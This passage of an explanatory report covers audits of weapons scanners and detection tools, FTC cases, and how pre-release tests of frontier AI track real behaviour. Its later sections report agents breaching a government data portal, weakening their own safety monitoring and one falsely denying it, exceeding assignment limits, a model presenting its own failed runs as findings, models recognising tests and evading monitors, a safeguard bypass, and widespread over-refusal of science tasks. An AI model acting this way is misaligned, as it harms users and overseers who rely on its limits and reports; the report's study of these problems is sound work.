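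Testers can also use the rule to work out how many trials they need. To support a claim that a scanner misses fewer than 1 gun in 100, they need about 300 passes without a miss, and for 1 in 10,000 they need 30,000. A single failure raises the ceiling from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a vendor that discards a failed run and starts again can't honestly use the lower figure unless it changed the product in between.

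The trials must be independent, and often they aren't. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, Corsight's software raised no false alerts at a threshold of 63. If each of the 3,988 passes were an independent trial, the false alert rate could be at most about 1 in 1,300. But 401 people made those passes, and someone who doesn't resemble anyone on the watchlist on one pass probably won't on the next. If we count people instead of passes, up to about 1 person in 134 could set off false alerts. The trials must also resemble real use. A thousand passes with the same large pistol provide little evidence of how well a system detects small handguns, and none of how well it detects knives.

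The rule shows why the school district needs seeded cases. Suppose 100,000 people walk through its scanner, 5,000 set off alerts, and guards find 60 weapons on them. The auditors then search 1,000 of the other 95,000 people and find nothing. Up to 0.3 per cent of the 95,000, or about 285 people, could still be carrying a weapon. The scanner may have caught every weapon, or as few as 60 out of 345, which is 17 per cent. To show by random searches that it caught at least 90 per cent, the auditors would have to search more than 30,000 people and find nothing. With seeded weapons, about 30 passes through the scanner without a miss would be enough, though only for the kinds of weapon the testers carried and the way they carried them.

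A school's own experience is weaker evidence than it feels. If three students bring guns in one year and the scanner catches all three, its miss rate could still be as high as 63 per cent. (The exact formula is necessary here, because 3/n is a poor approximation for such small numbers.)

### A month of scans in the New York subway

New York tested Evolv's scanners in the subway in the summer of 2024, after Mayor Eric Adams announced the plan at a press conference that City & State (2024) called theatrical. The police published the results in four sentences. They reported 2,749 scans at 20 stations over 30 days, with 118 false alarms, 12 knives and no guns, according to ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns*.

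| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per scan | 118 / 2,749 | 4.3% |
| Share of alerts that were wrong, if all 12 knives count as weapons | 118 / 130 | 91% |
| Share of alerts that were wrong, if none of the knives count | 130 / 130 | 100% |
| Share of guns detected | Unknown | Unknown |

The second and third rows differ because the police wouldn't say whether the knives were illegal blades or pocket knives that riders are allowed to carry. A definition written before the trial would have settled how to count them.

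The last row matters most, but the trial could not fill it in. The scanners may have found no guns because nobody scanned was carrying one, or because they missed some. Finding no guns is therefore not evidence that the scanners fail to detect them, although the Legal Aid Society's *Subway Scanners Found Zero Guns* calls the trial "objectively a failure". By the rule of three, up to about one rider in 900 could be carrying a gun even if the scanners never missed one. The false alarms are better evidence against the plan. At the trial's rate, scanning a million riders would produce about 43,000 of them.

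The scanner's speed also remained untested. The company has said that each scanner can screen up to 3,600 people an hour. At that rate, one machine could have done the month's scans in about 46 minutes. The police did not say how long each scan took, how many officers it needed or how many riders refused. They could have made the month a useful test by having a few officers carry disabled guns through the scanners.

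### A test that the vendor paid for and edited

Evolv already had a favourable test result to advertise. In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, tested the scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio, and scored it 2.84 out of 3. The company described the centre as a "fully independent third party".

IPVM, a research group that covers the security industry, later obtained more than 1,000 pages of documents about the test. IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results* reports that Evolv paid for the test, which two sources said cost about $20,000, and sponsored at least two luncheons at a listed price of $10,000 each. Evolv also drafted the scoring criteria, which gave far more weight to features such as working LED lights than to detecting weapons. An average over such criteria can hide a failure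 to detect weapons, since a scanner that scored 3 on 19 easy criteria and 0 on finding knives would still average 2.85.

The scanner did badly with knives. IPVM puts its knife detection rate at 53 per cent, while NBC Chicago's *FTC finds Evolv ‘made false claims,' ‘misrepresented' weapons detectors' capabilities* puts it at 58 per cent and says the scanner also missed two very small handguns. Those results were in a 52-page report that Evolv withheld from the public. The published version had 25 pages, and IPVM traced at least 14 drafts, with tracked changes under the names of Evolv executives.

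The centre replied that Evolv had only offered comments, and that the evaluators approved every change to their own remarks. It also called its paper a "report of observation", not a validation of the scanner. That may be a fair description of the paper, but it contradicts Evolv's advertising of the results as "third party validation". The centre did resist at least once, when Evolv's marketing chief asked it the day before publication to delete a low score.

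Evolv's best argument for confidentiality was that publishing the scanner's weaknesses would give attackers a blueprint. It offered the full report to customers who signed a confidentiality agreement. The security risk is a good reason to withhold which knives get through, but not the overall detection rate. From that rate, schools could have learned that the scanner missed almost half the knives in the test, without the company revealing which ones.

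### What different auditors can see and say

Payment puts pressure on an auditor, but access to the system and freedom to publish matter at least as much, and few auditors have both.

| Auditor | Usual access | Who pays | Freedom to publish | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer hired by the vendor | Vendor's records, on its terms | Vendor | Often limited by contract | Accepts the vendor's measure |
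| Public auditor | Official records | Taxpayers | High | Relies on whatever outcomes staff recorded |
| Academic | One site or operator that cooperates | Grants, a university or the operator | Usually high, but access can end | Tests one place or version, which readers then generalise |
| Campaign group or journalist | Public records, leaks and interviews | Donors, members, readers or investors | High | Counts missing evidence as proof of error |

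A reviewer paid by the vendor can still do useful work, but is unlikely to offer a harder test than the contract requires. Edgeworth, which SoundThinking paid, was right that Chicago's outcome codes miss many real shootings, although its support for the 97 per cent figure was much weaker. The platforms' auditors under the Digital Services Act also work for the companies they audit, and they are limited mainly by what the law requires them to check.

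Academics can test a deployed system only if someone gives them access. University of Michigan researchers could test Epic's sepsis model because their own hospitals used it. Outsiders, such as Lighthouse Reports in Amsterdam, have to rely on the operator's cooperation.

Critics have their own incentives. IPVM mentioned a shooting at a theme park that used Evolv's scanners, but noted that police had not confirmed how the guns got in. Evolv objects that news outlets have reported such cases as misses, even though police in one theme park case were investigating whether someone had jumped the fence or thrown a gun over it. The objection is sound, because a gun found inside a venue counts as a miss only if it went through the scanner.

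A critic can also calculate a figure from correct counts but mislabel it. A commentary published by Roosevelt House, a public policy institute at Hunter College, reports "a false positive rate of 90%" for the subway scanners, but that figure is the share of alerts that were wrong.

Raw counts help readers correct for an auditor's interests. *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, by Cera and Koppelman, reported that many customers loved Evolv's scanners. Its publisher, Hunterbrook Media, disclosed that an affiliated fund held Evolv shares at the time, but the article also includes some of the least flattering figures on the product. In Dorchester County, Maryland, the scanners raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans over seven months, and staff verified 123 weapons, or about one for every 272 alerts. False alarms occurred in 23 per cent of scans, more than five times the rate in the subway.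 School laptops and a more sensitive setting could both explain the difference.

Some customers in the article had run their own seeded trials. A security director in Madera, California, had police officers walk through with "every weapon imaginable", and a district in New Mexico said its staff tested the scanners routinely. Neither account gives the number of passes or misses, so other schools can learn little from them.

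### How the Federal Trade Commission tests a claim

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) takes action against deceptive advertising. It can ask what evidence a company had when it made an accuracy claim, without having to establish how accurate the product is. This puts the burden on the company, which is best placed to run a test. But the FTC usually starts after customers have bought the product, and it often settles, in which case no court decides whether the allegations were true.

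In November 2024 the FTC sued Evolv over its claims that its scanner would detect all weapons, ignore harmless items, be faster and more accurate than metal detectors, and cut labour costs by 70 per cent. The FTC alleged that in October 2022 a scanner at a school missed a seven-inch knife that was then used to stab a student. Officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50 per cent. Evolv had in effect advertised high detection and convenience together, although they required different sensitivity settings.

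The FTC also objected to the paid test. It alleged that Evolv failed to disclose that it had helped to design the experiment and worked with the testers to remove negative information, according to Ferguson's summary of the complaint in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024).

A federal magistrate judge approved the settlement on 5 December 2024. The order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Qualified people must have produced and evaluated this evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts as reliable. Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. Its interim chief executive said the FTC "did not challenge the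 fundamental effectiveness of our technology", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry*. The case was about advertising, but the complaint alleged that the scanners had failed to detect weapons in schools.

IntelliVision claimed that its face recognition software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and no gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for either claim, or for its claim that a photo or video could not fool the system. Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC* reports that the company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, when it had used images of about 100,000 people. In January 2025, the FTC finalized an order that prohibits IntelliVision from misrepresenting the software's accuracy or how it performs for people of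 different genders, ethnicities and skin tones.

No test can prove a claim of "zero bias". Even if a system made no mistakes with 1,000 people from each of two groups, the true error rate in either group could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence (the rule of three). A company can honestly claim only that any difference in error rates between the groups is smaller than a stated amount.

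Workado advertised its AI-text detector as 98.3 per cent accurate. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had neither built nor tested the detector's model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis, trained it on research abstracts written by humans and by ChatGPT, and published it free online. The 98.3 per cent figure came from their test on academic text. Workado sold the tool mainly for marketing copy and other plain prose, and said it also worked on text from Claude, Bard and GPT-4, none of which the students had used in training.

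The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5 per cent, and the model caught 53.2 per cent of the AI-written text. Only the lower figure became widely known, because the FTC called 53 per cent the tool's "accuracy rate" when it announced the case. In fact it is sensitivity. If both figures came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model wrongly flagged only about 4 per cent of the human ones:

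(53.2 + 95.8) / 2 = 74.5

A coin toss would wrongly flag half of all human-written texts. The FTC's comparison with a coin toss is therefore fair for a marketer who submits only AI-written copy, which is how the complaint uses it, but not for the tool as a whole. Workado's claim was still badly wrong for the text its customers submitted. It was also unusually easy to check, because the contrary results were already public.

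The FTC approved the final order 3-0 in August 2025. It requires Workado to have and keep competent evidence for any claim about such a tool, and to email eligible customers about the settlement. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the company must also post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. This may be the most useful term in any of the three orders, because buyers could see before paying if a figure came from the wrong kind of text.

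"Competent and reliable" remains a loose standard. None of the orders specifies a sample size, a base rate or a test in live use. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says standards for AI performance claims are still developing but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model.

### US enforcement through 2026

The FTC has since narrowed its work on AI but still pursues false claims. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* quotes the agency's reasoning that almost all tools have both legal and illegal uses. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a "dual approach", with less enforcement over what AI products can do but continued action against companies that misdescribe them.

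Later cases fit that description. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalized orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms, which agreed to pay a total of $930,000 over allegations that they had deceived customers about an AI-powered "active listening" marketing service. The FTC also resolved cases against Growth Cave in January and Air AI in March, according to *Operation AI Comply* (2026), a timeline from the trade publication Everything-PR. The largest judgments in that set of cases concerned promises about earnings, not product accuracy.

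The FTC's proposed policy statement of 1 July 2026 would treat steering an AI model away from a correct answer without telling users as possible deception, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). Although the statement has "accuracy" in its title, it does not deal with vendors' error rates. In October the agency also sent subpoenas of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking for marketing materials and internal documents, as International Business Times' *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports.

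An agency that focuses on false claims has less power over a vendor that makes none. A company could respond to the Workado order by testing its product properly, or by replacing "98 per cent accurate" with "trusted by professionals". The second response would leave buyers with even less information, unless they required test results before buying.

### Whom the remedies reach

The Evolv order let some schools cancel their contracts. Schools that had signed between April 2022 and June 2023 were eligible unless they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, bought 15 or more scanners, or added more after an initial period of use. The exclusions presumably reflect the idea that these schools knew what they were buying. The eligible contracts brought in about 4 per cent of Evolv's recurring revenue, Cera and Koppelman report.

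Of the 65 eligible customers, five cancelled. They had 24 scanners and were paying about $445,000 a year, according to Evolv (2025), which presented the result as a sign of the product's value. Most of these customers did prefer to keep their scanners, but that doesn't show that the scanners catch most weapons, because a school rarely learns about a knife that got through unless somebody uses it. Cancelling also brought no refund of past fees and left the school to find and pay for a replacement.

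The FTC had little power to go further. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court ruled that the agency could not obtain refunds under the part of the law it later used against Evolv, which allows only orders about present and future conduct. Ferguson thought that letting schools cancel was at "the very edge" of the agency's authority. Holyoak (*Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2024) supported the case but thought the cancellation right exceeded that authority, because it rewrote contracts and released customers from payments they owed. Another part of the law allows refunds and the undoing of contracts, but the agency had not brought the case under it.

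Refunds would in any case have gone to the schools, which were Evolv's customers, rather than to the student who was stabbed or the students whose bags guards searched every morning. The complaint against Workado warns that a detector could lead to a student being wrongly accused of cheating or a journalist's article being rejected, but the notices under the order go only to people who used the tool, not to those accused because of it. Workado paid no penalty, according to the law firm Benesch. New York's service credits for missed gunfire also went to the city, not to anyone whom the police reached late.

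Michigan's false fraud findings are the main exception among the cases in the earlier sections. The unemployment agency gave refunds to people it had accused, and a later settlement paid roughly $6,700 per claimant before any legal fees. They could get this money because the agency had billed them by name and taken their wages and tax refunds, so its records showed whom it had harmed and by how much. Even so, the settlement came more than eight years after the agency stopped issuing fully automated findings. People harmed by a miss seldom have such a record, and someone searched by guards after a false alarm may have nothing to claim for except the search.

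## How well do pre-deployment tests of frontier AI predict what happens after release?

Benchmarks have mostly overstated how useful frontier AI models turn out to be when someone checks the finished work. Behaviour tests have missed some serious problems, and OpenAI built one of its most revealing tests only after an incident. Developers have published some error rates for misuse filters on live traffic, but apparently not the share of dangerous requests that get through.

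### What developers test and report

A developer that releases a new model usually publishes a system card, a report on how it tested the model and what protections it added. Benchmarks test the model's ability in fields such as mathematics, programming and office work. Tests of dangerous capabilities cover skills such as breaking into computers or planning laboratory work with viruses. Behaviour tests check for actions nobody asked for, such as exceeding its permissions or hiding a failure from the user. Safeguard tests measure how reliably the model and the filters around it refuse harmful requests, and how often they refuse harmless ones.

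Most of these tests produce percentages, but for dangerous capabilities OpenAI assigns a level. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), it treats all three models in the family, Sol, Terra and Luna, as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but none as "High" in AI self-improvement. The level helps determine which safeguards OpenAI adds. It doesn't forecast how many people will misuse the model, so nobody can check it against later incidents as they could an error rate.

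Some evidence from use can be available before a model's public release. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) on 26 June, when access was limited to a small group of partners at the US government's request. The main card followed on 9 July.

### High scores and unfinished work

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Epoch also gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*.

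In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Kelly Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded the results by the standards it expects of its employees. The same two models led, but met only 65 per cent of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if it had come from an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was studying to finish their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models' abilities.

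In November the index was a poor guide even to which model was better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the index. None of the six models tested met the employee standard, so the benchmarks overstated how close the models were to doing the job. But the tasks came from a single employer, and Epoch had removed one, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could already do it acceptably most of the time. Keeping it would have raised the scores.

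*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test based on freelance projects, such as floor plans and animated advertisements. According to The Decoder, it has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth a combined $144,000. Human judges compare the AI's files with those a paid professional delivered, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's are at least as good. The best system scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent in mid-2026. In November Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2. High benchmark scores still overstate what models can deliver to a client, but by much less than they did a year ago.

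Human judging is expensive, so the team behind the index also built an automated judge. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that this judge was too lenient on two later models. The team had set its threshold so that it accepted about 3 per cent of the work of four earlier models, the same rate as human judges. It then accepted 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3 per cent for human judges, and 18.8 per cent of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3 per cent.

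The automated judge passed about 43 of GPT-5.5's 240 projects when only 15 should have passed, so its precision was at most 35 per cent. Distribution shift probably explains this, since newer models make mistakes that are harder to see. For example, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file. The automated judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it could help developers compare models but not decide whether one is good enough.

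Public tests also lose value as developers learn what is in them. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark sets professional tasks from 44 occupations, and the data company Mercor has extended it with tasks that it held back from publication. The table gives scores in per cent:

| Model | Public tasks | Held-out tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6 | 65.3 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6 | 62.9 | 22.7 |
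| Grok 4.6 | 86.0 | 61.8 | 24.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5 | 58.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2 | 57.8 | 27.4 |

Fable 5 has the lowest score on the public tasks and the highest on the held-out ones. Harder tasks alone should have left the models in roughly the same order, so the uneven drop suggests that the public scores overstate some models' abilities more than others', perhaps because their developers trained them on similar tasks. Mercor sells data to AI developers, so it has an interest in showing that public benchmarks are unreliable, but the change in ranking is hard to dismiss.

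### Getting it right every time

A model can meet most of a task's requirements and still rarely complete a task without a mistake. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of 91 office tasks whose source material is spread across emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the criteria than any other model, but met all of them on only 3 per cent of tasks. Even a model with an independent 85 per cent chance of meeting each of a task's 20 criteria would meet all 20 only about 4 per cent of the time.

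Kelly and colleagues at Google found a smaller gap on questions that people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), the five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of 544 questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question. As a rough comparison, a model with an independent 97 per cent chance of success on each try would get five in a row right 86 per cent of the time. The single-try score therefore overstates how far a company can rely on a model to repeat a simple job unchecked. It is a fair guide for someone who asks one question once, although the exam is probably harder for models than everyday questions of the same kind, because the researchers built it from questions some model had already got wrong.

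### Timing programmers at work

METR, a research group that tests frontier models, measured how much AI helps experienced software developers. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. With the tools of early 2025, they took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, the programmer Simon Willison reports. Afterwards they believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. Strong scores on programming benchmarks and the developers' own impressions had both overstated the benefit.

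That result is now too old to use for current models. METR began a larger follow-up trial in August 2025, but METR (2026) warned that the data were unreliable. Many more developers had declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse, so the trial probably understates the benefit.

The effect can be large. Suppose AI halves the working time of half of all developers and makes no difference to the rest, so the average saving is 25 per cent. If four in five of the developers who benefit refuse to take part, the trial will measure a saving of about 8 per cent. METR thought that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes it as calling its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

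### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

By mid-2025 the leading models were beating experts on several biology benchmarks. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent on the Virology Capabilities Test, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent (Götting et al., 2025). Developers and governments worried that a model with this knowledge could help a beginner produce a dangerous virus.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much such models, including o3, helped beginners in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. A randomly chosen half could use the internet without AI, and the other half could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked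 alone, with goals but no instructions, on five tasks that together modelled virus production, using a type of virus common in gene therapy research. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

The main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks. The researchers had planned the size of the trial around one set of assumptions, and experts and experienced forecasters had separately predicted the results:

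| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted by forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The forecasters expected AI to more than double the success rate, but the researchers found no significant difference. The benchmarks therefore seem to have overstated how much these models could help a novice in the lab. However, nine successes are too few to rule out a substantial benefit. At 95 per cent confidence, AI could have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

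Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In cell culture, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked across four tasks. The researchers' pooled estimate is that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

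The chat records help explain the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. Experts write the questions in most biology benchmarks, but a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The models often made mistakes in the cloning task, which required them to analyse genetic sequences. Participants with AI requested the right materials about as often as those without it, and people who used the models more did not do better at cell culture. Both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

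The organisers supplied a working laboratory and switched off the safeguards, which probably made success easier than it would be for someone misusing AI in secret. They also banned outside help and study between sessions, which probably made it harder. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The models are well over a year old, and the trial did not measure how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills.

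Tests of dangerous capabilities can also understate what a model knows, because a model that refuses to answer looks the same as one that can't. To allow for this, OpenAI counted refusals as successes in some of the biology tests reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), so those scores are a cautious upper limit on what the model knows. A model that answers 60 per cent of the questions correctly and refuses another 20 per cent would score 80 per cent. The method is sensible for deciding on safeguards but confusing for comparing models, because a new model could score higher just by refusing more often.

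### Incidents that tests did not prevent

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In June one of its agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government did not hear about it until September.

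On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI said this might be harmless over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Its earlier tests presumably had not shown the same behaviour, or it would have had a better explanation.

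These disclosures don't give an error rate, because OpenAI hasn't published how many tasks its agents carried out and some incidents may have gone unnoticed. They do show that a percentage on a behaviour test doesn't convey how much harm an agent can cause, since a single breach of a government system matters more than thousands of small lapses.

The best evidence of what earlier tests had missed comes from OpenAI's response to another incident, involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Afterwards OpenAI built a test of whether its models would stay within the limits of an assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded them 48 per cent of the time, and the newer GPT-6 Astra never did. At Sol's rate, ten trials would have had a better than 99 per cent chance of producing at least one failure. If OpenAI did not see the problem earlier, its tests probably left out the situation that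 triggers it, and would have understated how often Sol exceeded its limits however many times OpenAI ran them.

Astra's perfect score is harder to interpret. A test based on a known incident can show that a developer has fixed that problem, but the next incident may be different. Six days after publishing Astra's system card, OpenAI added a clarification that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". It also explained which behaviour tests it had built after training the model, and how one of them related to the training and the Hugging Face incident. These details matter because a model may do well on a test that resembles its training without behaving well elsewhere.

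### Forecasting from real tasks

Developers can rely less on invented situations by testing a new model on work that people have already given to an old one. OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, to forecast GPT-6 Astra's behaviour, and predicted about half as many serious flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This kind of test has a realistic mix of tasks, so it avoids the base-rate problem of a test made up entirely of temptations. It is also large enough to reveal fairly rare behaviour. If a kind of misconduct never occurred in 54,000 independent tasks, the rule of three would put its true rate below about 1 in 18,000. But an agent doing a million tasks a day could still engage in it up to 55 times daily.

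The reliability of "half as many" depends on the number of flags. Chance could easily explain 10 flags for Sol and 5 for Astra, but it would be an unlikely explanation for 40 and 20. The flags also come from a monitor, a detection system with its own misses and false alarms. If Astra's misconduct is harder for the monitor to recognise than Sol's, the forecast will be too low.

OpenAI's staff also aren't typical users, and may give their agents clearer instructions or more access than customers do. OpenAI planned to monitor the model after release, so it could compare the forecast with the actual rate of flags if it kept the same monitor and threshold. Without that comparison, outsiders can't tell whether the forecast was too high or too low.

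Tests of a model on its own can also make a product look worse than it is. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that in two tests its new models more often failed to mention obstacles to their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. The tests therefore probably overstate how often Codex users will encounter the problem, though other products built on the same models may not include those instructions.

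### Misuse filters as detection systems

Developers run misuse classifiers alongside their models. These are usually smaller models that score requests and answers for signs of danger. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the answer or sends the request to a less capable model. The system's false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks, also called the false refusal rate.

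Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports results from both a test and real traffic. In the test, the system refused 95.6 per cent of 10,000 computer-generated attempts to get forbidden information, while the unprotected model refused 14 per cent. On a sample of real traffic, the classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on live traffic for an improved system.

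If one request in 10,000 is dangerous and all the extra refusals are mistakes, then with 95.6 per cent sensitivity and a false refusal rate of 0.38 per cent, only about 2.5 per cent of blocked requests would be dangerous. Cutting false refusals to 0.05 per cent would raise that share to 16 per cent. Even then, most blocked requests would be harmless, which is a good reason not to treat a single flag as proof of bad intent.

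Average refusal rates can also understate how badly refusals affect particular users. Claude Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of tasks when outside testers ran it on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*. Its safeguards had flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Another tester, Vals AI, reported that the model refused almost all biology and cybersecurity questions.

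These results are compatible with a low overall refusal rate. If technical tasks like these make up 1 per cent of traffic and the system refuses 35 per cent of them, those refusals add only 0.35 percentage points to the overall rate. A biologist would still find the model close to unusable for some work. Errors were similarly concentrated in the test of Corsight's face recognition, where one person caused most of the false alerts.

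Refusals also make the ability scores harder to interpret. When Fable 5's safeguards flagged a task, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over partway through, and the system recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the answer. Artificial Analysis published blended scores that included the older model's answers. Vals AI published two scores, one that included those answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The blended score is closer to what a customer gets, but it may understate what the newer model can do without its filters.

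The number of dangerous requests that get through is much harder to measure, because a successful attacker won't report the miss and an answer may look harmless on its own. If one unflagged conversation in 100,000 were dangerous, experts would have to read 100,000 randomly chosen ones, on average, to find a single case. Testers can run a seeded trial with paid attackers, but real attackers may be more patient or use methods the testers have not thought of.

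*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, recounts that the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because someone had reported one method of getting around its safeguards. The incident suggests that Anthropic's tests had overstated how well the safeguards would resist attack. It doesn't establish the safeguards' sensitivity in use, because the method could have been rare and difficult or something that thousands of people could copy.

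OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests from real users and on requests written by human attackers. It reports that Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer harmless requests. Improvement on both measures is good evidence of a better safeguard, because changing the refusal threshold alone would have improved only one. The rates on these requests would be misleading estimates for ordinary traffic, most of which is easy to classify.

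### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test. Researchers call signs of this recognition "evaluation awareness". Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often knew when it was being tested. OpenAI also tracks "metagaming", where a model's written reasoning refers to how it will be graded or rewarded.

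Such signs have become common. The safety research company Apollo Research found them in 41.1 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model reasoned at length, according to Forkast. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of awareness than in its predecessor, and in some tests the new model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz quotes both findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026).

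How much this distorts a result depends on what the model does once it recognises the test. Suppose it then behaves perfectly and otherwise behaves as it would in use:

rate in use = rate in the test / (1 − share of tests recognised)

If the model recognises 41.1 per cent of tests, a measured misconduct rate of 1 per cent implies about 1.7 per cent in use, which would be a modest error. But the model may recognise tests without writing that it has. If it recognised 95 per cent of them, the same measured rate would imply 20 per cent in use.

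Both calculations assume the worst about how a model reacts when it suspects a test. The model may instead behave the same way, in which case its suspicion doesn't change the result. It may even behave worse, treating an obviously artificial situation as a game and doing things it would not do to a real customer, so that the test overstates the problem.

To test whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, researchers can change its awareness while keeping the situation the same. Comparing runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't can't establish this, because the situations may differ. A contrived scenario, for example, may be both easier to recognise as a test and more likely to prompt misbehaviour. Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent awareness of a test. In some cases the model then misbehaved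 more often, so its awareness had probably made those results look better than its ordinary behaviour. The size of the effect doesn't carry over to other models, and suppressing the signals may also have disturbed other parts of the model's reasoning.

Researchers can also rely less on what a model writes about its reasoning. According to Forkast, OpenAI found that monitors that see only a model's actions worked better on GPT-6 Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra's reasoning was harder to follow. Past user tasks should also be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. A model may still recognise them, because an agent that sends an email or deletes a file in a test needs a simulated system to respond, and an unrealistic response can reveal that it is a test.

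## Do the lessons of detection audits apply to frontier AI?

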